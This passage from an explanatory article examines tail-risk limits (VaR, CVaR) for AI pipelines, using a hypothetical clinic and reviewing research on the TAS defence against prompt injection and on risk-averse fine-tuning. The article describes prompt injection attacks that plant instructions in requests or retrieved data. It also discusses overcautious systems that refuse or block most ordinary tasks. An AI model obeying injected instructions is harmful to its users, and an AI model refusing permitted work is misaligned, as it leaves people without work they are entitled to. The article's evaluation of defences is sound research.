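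A stable average can also hide a change for one person. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats reliability as a property of a model and its user together. If all of pipeline C's breaches came from a doctor who sends 2% of the requests, the breach rate for that doctor would be 0.5%, compared with 0.01% overall. A test on the clinic's overall mix of requests would be little help in predicting the breach rate at a second clinic where most doctors work as that one does.

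### Testing agents separately

Testing agents one at a time doesn't require longer tests if their failure rates are bounded together. Suppose ten agents each complete n runs without failure, and agent i has failure rate pᵢ. The chance of this result is at most e^(−n·Σpᵢ), so Σpᵢ is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. By the union bound, the pipeline's failure rate is also below 3/n. With 300 clean runs per agent, this gives a bound of 1% for the pipeline, whereas adding ten separate bounds would give 10%.

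The calculation holds only if each agent's test inputs match those it gets in the pipeline. The clinic's writing agent leaked almost three times as often in the pipeline as on clean passages. Simulated tools cause a similar problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the company Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes. In the simulation, tools that change data return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover side effects or what the real systems store. At the clinic, a test like this would miss patient files that the pipeline writes to a log.

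Separate testing can still save runs if the clinic stores real outputs from one agent and feeds them to the next. Mixed files appear in 1% of runs, and the filtering writer leaks in 1% of those, so 10,000 end-to-end runs, or 20,000 agent runs, should produce one leak. The clinic could instead run the retrieval agent 10,000 times, keep the roughly 100 sets of mixed files, and run the writer ten times on each. That takes about 11,000 agent runs and should produce about ten leaks. But repeated runs on the same files are not independent, so ten leaks from one unusual set would be much weaker evidence than ten leaks from ten different sets.

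## What tail limits cost in task performance

Even if the clinic has tested its four pipelines well enough to trust the figures, it still has to decide how many correct letters to give up for lower tail risk. Pipeline B gets 97% of letters right but has a CVaR of 800 records at α = 1%. Pipeline D has a CVaR of 1 record but gets only 80% of letters right.

### Three ways to combine safety and success

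One option is to maximise success under a tail limit. With a limit on CVaR at 1%, the clinic would choose as follows:

| CVaR limit | Pipelines within the limit | Choice | Success | Average records exposed in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A, B, C, D | B | 97% | 80,000 |
| 25 | A, C, D | C | 95% | 2,000 |
| 15 | A, D | A | 93% | 3,000 |
| 5 | D | D | 80% | 10,000 |

Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 25 prevents nearly all the exposure and reduces success by only two points. But a tight tail limit can reduce both success and average safety. Lowering the limit to 15 reduces success by another two points and raises average exposure by half. At 5, success falls 13 more points, and the clinic exposes over three times as many records as with A. In return, it avoids first C's breaches of 2,000 records and then A's leaks of 10.

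A VaR limit of 5 records at the same α does not reduce task success, because it excludes only pipeline A and the clinic can still choose B.

The clinic could instead maximise a weighted sum, success − w · CVaR, where w is the success it would give up to lower CVaR by one record. It would choose B if w is below 0.0026 percentage points, C if w is between 0.0026 and 0.2, A between 0.2 and 1.44, and D above 1.44. Few people could say whether lowering CVaR by one record is worth 0.1 or 0.3 points of success, so a limit in records is easier to discuss.

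Training algorithms often turn a limit into a weight anyway. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, train simulated robots to maximise reward minus λ times the CVaR of a safety cost. They adjust the weight λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (CVaR of recent episodes − limit))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls once it complies, so the engineer only has to state the limit.

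A CVaR limit can select a pipeline that no weight would. If pipeline A's success rate were 86%, a CVaR limit of 15 would still select it, but for every w either C or D would score higher. The clinic would lose little if no weight selected A, because it could send 45% of requests to C and the rest to D at random. This would give the same CVaR as A, 10, and a success rate of about 87%.

The third way is a lexicographic order, which ranks safety first and uses task success only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes such an order for AI systems, with an instruction to shut down ranked above any other task. This works well for a clear command but less well for a risk that is never quite zero. In one of the paper's examples, a robot may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee because doing so violates the higher requirement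 not to kill. Any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that applied the rule strictly would never drive, much as Harsanyi's follower of maximin would never cross a street.

Under a strict ranking by CVaR, the clinic would choose D over any pipeline with a CVaR of 1.01, even one that got every letter right. A system that refused every request would rank above D, because its CVaR is 0. *SPA* (2025) presents a method for training language models to put harmlessness before helpfulness. It concludes that fully optimising harmlessness before turning to helpfulness is infeasible, and its formal definition replaces the best possible level of harmlessness with an "acceptable" one. With that change, ranking safety first becomes a limit like the ones in the table.

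### A shared risk budget for tool-using agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a tail limit to language-model agents that use tools. Its system, TAS, gives each run a budget of 20 cost points and checks each step against the points remaining.

A set of rules gives every tool call a score. The score starts at 0.5 points for a low-risk call, 2 for medium, 6 for high and 12 for critical, with the risk level based on keywords, personal data and outside recipients. It is then multiplied by 0.8 if the call only reads, 1.3 if it writes, 1.8 if it sends something and 2.2 if it can't be undone. An outside recipient multiplies the score by a further 1.8, and personal data by up to 2.5. A language model also rates the call, and TAS combines the two scores.

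By the rules alone, a call that reads a file at the clinic would use 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points, so one run could make 50 such calls. A call to a tool named "send_email" that sent a referral letter to another hospital would use at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39 points, which is nearly twice the budget. The language model's rating might lower that figure, but a clinic whose work includes sending such letters would probably need different rules.

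Before a step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, prices each one and takes a spectral measure (a weighted average of quantiles) over the worst 5%. It then compares the result with the remaining budget:

1. If the result is lower, the agent takes the step.
2. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and the run ends.
3. If the result is higher, TAS rejects the step, restores the previous state and makes the agent try another action. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

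The cost of each completed step is subtracted from the budget, so a risky start leaves less for later steps. However, TAS limits the tail risk of the next step, not of the whole run. Suppose each of ten steps has just under a 5% chance of slightly exceeding the entire budget and otherwise costs nothing. Every step would pass, but about 40% of runs would exceed the budget.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three benchmarks. The most complete results come from Agent Security Bench, where they tested Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A direct prompt injection puts the attacker's instructions in the request, and an indirect one puts them in material that the agent retrieves. The table gives averages over the four models. For its last column, the researchers replaced the tail measure with the mean.

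| Outcome | No defence | TAS | TAS with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed | 76.89% | 45.15% | 78.94% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 48.60% | 29.73% | 46.75% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 61.81% | 63.63% | 58.94% |

TAS considerably reduced successful attacks with no apparent loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Nearly half of the direct injections still succeeded against it, while the best alternative defences let through 63.91% of direct and 46.03% of indirect injections. TAS also used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

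Pan and colleagues report headline average safety improvements of 47.95% for direct injection and 70.25% for indirect injection, but the averages above give relative reductions of only 41% and 39%. Adding two smaller models from the appendix reproduces the 47.95% for direct injection but gives only about 43% for indirect injection.

The last column is weaker evidence for tail measures than it looks, because both versions used the same budget. The mean of the sampled costs is never higher than the mean of the worst 5%, so the check is more lenient when it uses the mean. A fair test would have lowered the budget for the mean until both versions completed equally many ordinary tasks. Leniency also can't explain why the version with the mean completed fewer of those tasks, so something else probably changed too.

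Another ablation is just as puzzling. Removing the spectral weights reportedly raised the success rate of direct injections against GPT-4o from 40.35% to 67.50%. Yet the weights are proportional to e^u, where u runs from 0.95 to 1, so the heaviest is only 5% larger than the lightest. The measure is practically CVaR at α = 5%, and dropping the weights would change it by less than 3%.

The main tests also count all successful attacks equally, regardless of how much harm each one does, so they don't measure the tail. Pan and colleagues did plot the distribution of step costs, which had a much smaller tail under TAS, but they calculated those costs with the same scorer that TAS uses to reject steps. Evidence from a separate measure of harm, such as money lost or records exposed, would be more convincing.

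### Training on the worst answers

Developers can also build caution into a model when they fine-tune it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The established method, Safe RLHF, maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the mean of a harm score below a limit. The new method instead compares the model's distribution of harm with that of a reference model, quantile by quantile, and lets the developer choose how much each quantile counts.

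Before safety training, the model gave safe answers to 55% of the test prompts, according to the harm score. The table compares three of the weightings with the limit on the mean.

| Training target | Safe answers | Mean harm | Harm by its own tail measure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mean | 93% | – | – | – |
| VaR | 88% | Higher | No clear change | Lower |
| CVaR | 97% | Higher | Lower | Lower |
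| Exponential weights | 96% | No clear change | Lower | Similar |

CVaR training improved the worst answers, as intended. But it puts no weight on the others, which became somewhat more harmful on average even though more answers passed as safe. The clinic makes a similar trade-off when it moves from C to A. Exponential weights emphasise the tail without ignoring ordinary answers, which seems the better compromise here. The VaR model was the worst of the three and varied greatly between training runs. All the results rest on three runs per method, and the same harm score was used to train the models and to evaluate their answers. On a separate set of harmful prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the CVaR model had a small advantage over Safe RLHF, winning 28.6% of comparisons and losing 24.9%.

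An earlier approach, risk-averse fine-tuning, dates from 2024. It samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model on the worst of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used it to train separate versions of a very small model, Pythia-70M, at different values of α. These are the scores of the most and least cautious versions, where higher is better:

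| Task | Trained on | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

For film reviews, the cautious version did better in the tail but worse on the broader average, although that drop is well within the variation between training runs. For harmless answers, it did better on both measures, but the score measures only harm, so caution may still have reduced helpfulness.

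The objective can also understate the clinic's risk from rare prompts that expose many records. It calculates CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, which protects against rare bad answers, but then takes the mean over prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always expose 1,000 records and the rest expose none. CVaR is 1,000 for those prompts and 0 for the others, so the objective is 10, whereas CVaR at 1% over all runs is 1,000.

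Liu and colleagues introduced a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can change how cautious it is without retraining. At α = 20%, a level left out of training, it scored 8.54 on harmless answers, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level. An untrained model scored only 0.98 when its prompt described the desired caution. The lowest α in training was 10%, so these results provide little evidence about a 1% tail.

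### Limiting refusals instead of harm

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) limits the losses caused by caution, which reverses the usual arrangement. The method runs each answer through a series of filters in order of priority. Every filter has a score and a threshold, and the first score above its threshold triggers a response such as a refusal, a warning or a second attempt. The operator sets a limit on the average loss from each response, and the method finds the lowest thresholds that stay within those limits.

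Suppose the clinic lets a privacy filter block 3% of letters and a second filter, for invented facts, block another 2%. Out of 1,000 letters, the privacy filter blocks the 30 with the highest privacy scores. The second filter blocks the 20 with the highest invention scores among the remaining 970. The first threshold is the VaR of the privacy score at α = 3%. Setting the thresholds in order avoids searching every combination, because each threshold depends only on those before it.

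The method guarantees, with some adjustment for the finite number of test cases, that average costs stay within their budgets on new cases drawn in the same way. Joshi and colleagues tried it on answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, using 500 cases to set the thresholds and 500 to test them. Two filters checked for different kinds of harmful content, and a third measured the model's uncertainty. They varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the largest cost observed, over ten random splits of the data. Average costs stayed close to their budgets, and the answers that got through had a lower total cost than with an older method that treats the limits as separate statistical tests.

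The guarantee limits refusals but not the harm from letters that the filter allows. If 10% of letters leaked records, a filter permitted to block only 3% of letters would have to let most of the leaks through. The method suits a clinic that knows how many refusals its doctors will tolerate, but the clinic needs a separate limit on harm.

### When caution is cheap and when it leads to inaction

Caution reduces performance only slightly when there is a safe way to do the same job. On ten simulated tasks, Keswani and colleagues compared their CVaR method with four methods that limit the mean cost. Six of the tasks had speed limits, which a robot can obey while still making progress. On four of these six, the CVaR method earned more reward than any of the mean-cost methods that kept their average cost within the limit.

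On the four navigation tasks, the CVaR method earned 7% to 38% less reward than the best other method, probably because the direct route to a target often passes close to hazards. On one of them its average cost was also higher, 19.2 compared with 4.0, so it gave up reward without being safer. The method also changes how the robots learn about rewards, which makes it hard to say how much of any difference comes from CVaR. When Keswani and colleagues lowered only α, from 100% to 20%, costs fell and rewards stayed similar.

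Defences for language-model agents differ widely in how much useful work they allow. Pan and colleagues compared several on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data:

| Defence | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: attacks that succeed | GPT-5.2: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.51% | 56.74% | 6.78% | 76.91% |
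| AgentSentinel | 4.96% | 10.19% | 4.41% | 14.59% |
| GuardAgent | 5.04% | 34.93% | 1.41% | 50.04% |
| TAS | 3.93% | 63.32% | 1.36% | 76.43% |

With GPT-5.2, GuardAgent and TAS let through almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks under GuardAgent. AgentSentinel stopped most attacks on GPT-4o, but it also kept the agent from completing most of its tasks. An agent can also look safe because it is incapable. Without any defence, no attack on Qwen2 72B succeeded, but the model completed only about 9% of the tasks.

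Pan and colleagues also report a low "false positive rate" of 36.68% for TAS with GPT-4o, but they calculate it as 100% minus the share of tasks completed. By that measure, an agent with no defence scores 43.26%, although it cannot raise false alarms. An actual false positive rate would be the share of harmless steps that TAS rejected.

When the scorer makes errors, caution reduces task performance more. Deliberately corrupting 10% of the risk scores hardly changed the success rate of direct injections, which went from 45.15% to 45.61%, but it lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.63% to 59.37%.

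If an engineer can recognise the dangerous requests in advance, the clinic may not need a more cautious pipeline. Suppose again that C's fault occurs only in the 0.1% of requests that mention an archived file. Passing those requests to a member of staff would remove every breach. Even if the clinic counted all those requests as failures, C's success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas replacing C with D would lower it by 15 points.

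### Who should set α and the limit

A limit means little without its α. The table shows which pipeline has the highest success rate within each combination:

| CVaR limit | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D, 80% | D, 80% | C, 95% |
| 15 | A, 93% | A, 93% | C, 95% |
| 25 | A, 93% | C, 95% | C, 95% |
| 250 | C, 95% | C, 95% | B, 97% |

With a limit of 5 records, changing α from 1% to 5% raises success by 15 points but allows C's archive breaches again. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 points and tails from the worst 1% of outputs to the worst 75%. With a larger budget or a wider tail, the agent did more useful work and more attacks succeeded. They chose a budget of 20 points and a 5% tail after seeing results on the benchmark they used for their main comparison, so TAS may look somewhat better than it would on new attacks.

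Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing α. People follow a regulation or try several values, and studies of energy systems often use 1% to 10%. Researchers could also infer α from people's choices in experiments, but nobody has turned this into a rule for language models.

The size of a test limits how small α can be. In a test of 10,000 runs, the tail contains 100 runs at α = 1% but only one at α = 0.01%, which is too few for a reliable average. But CVaR adds nothing to the mean unless α is smaller than the share of runs that leak. The clinic can't always meet both conditions, since C leaks in only 0.01% of runs.

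Whoever chooses α should do so before seeing the results. C's vendor would prefer 5%, where C has a lower CVaR than A, and A's vendor would prefer 1%. If users can adjust α after release, those who find the system too cautious may also be tempted to raise it. Liu and colleagues recommend that medical, legal and emergency services restrict users to a tested range and log every change.

The clinic shouldn't set the limit alone, because it benefits from the letters while patients bear most of the harm from leaks. A regulator or a patients' group could set the maximum exposure and let the clinic choose the most successful pipeline within that limit. But patients are also harmed when a letter fails. Pipeline D would get 2,000 letters in 10,000 wrong, and a patient waiting for a cancer referral might reasonably accept a small risk of a leak in exchange for a better chance that her letter is right.
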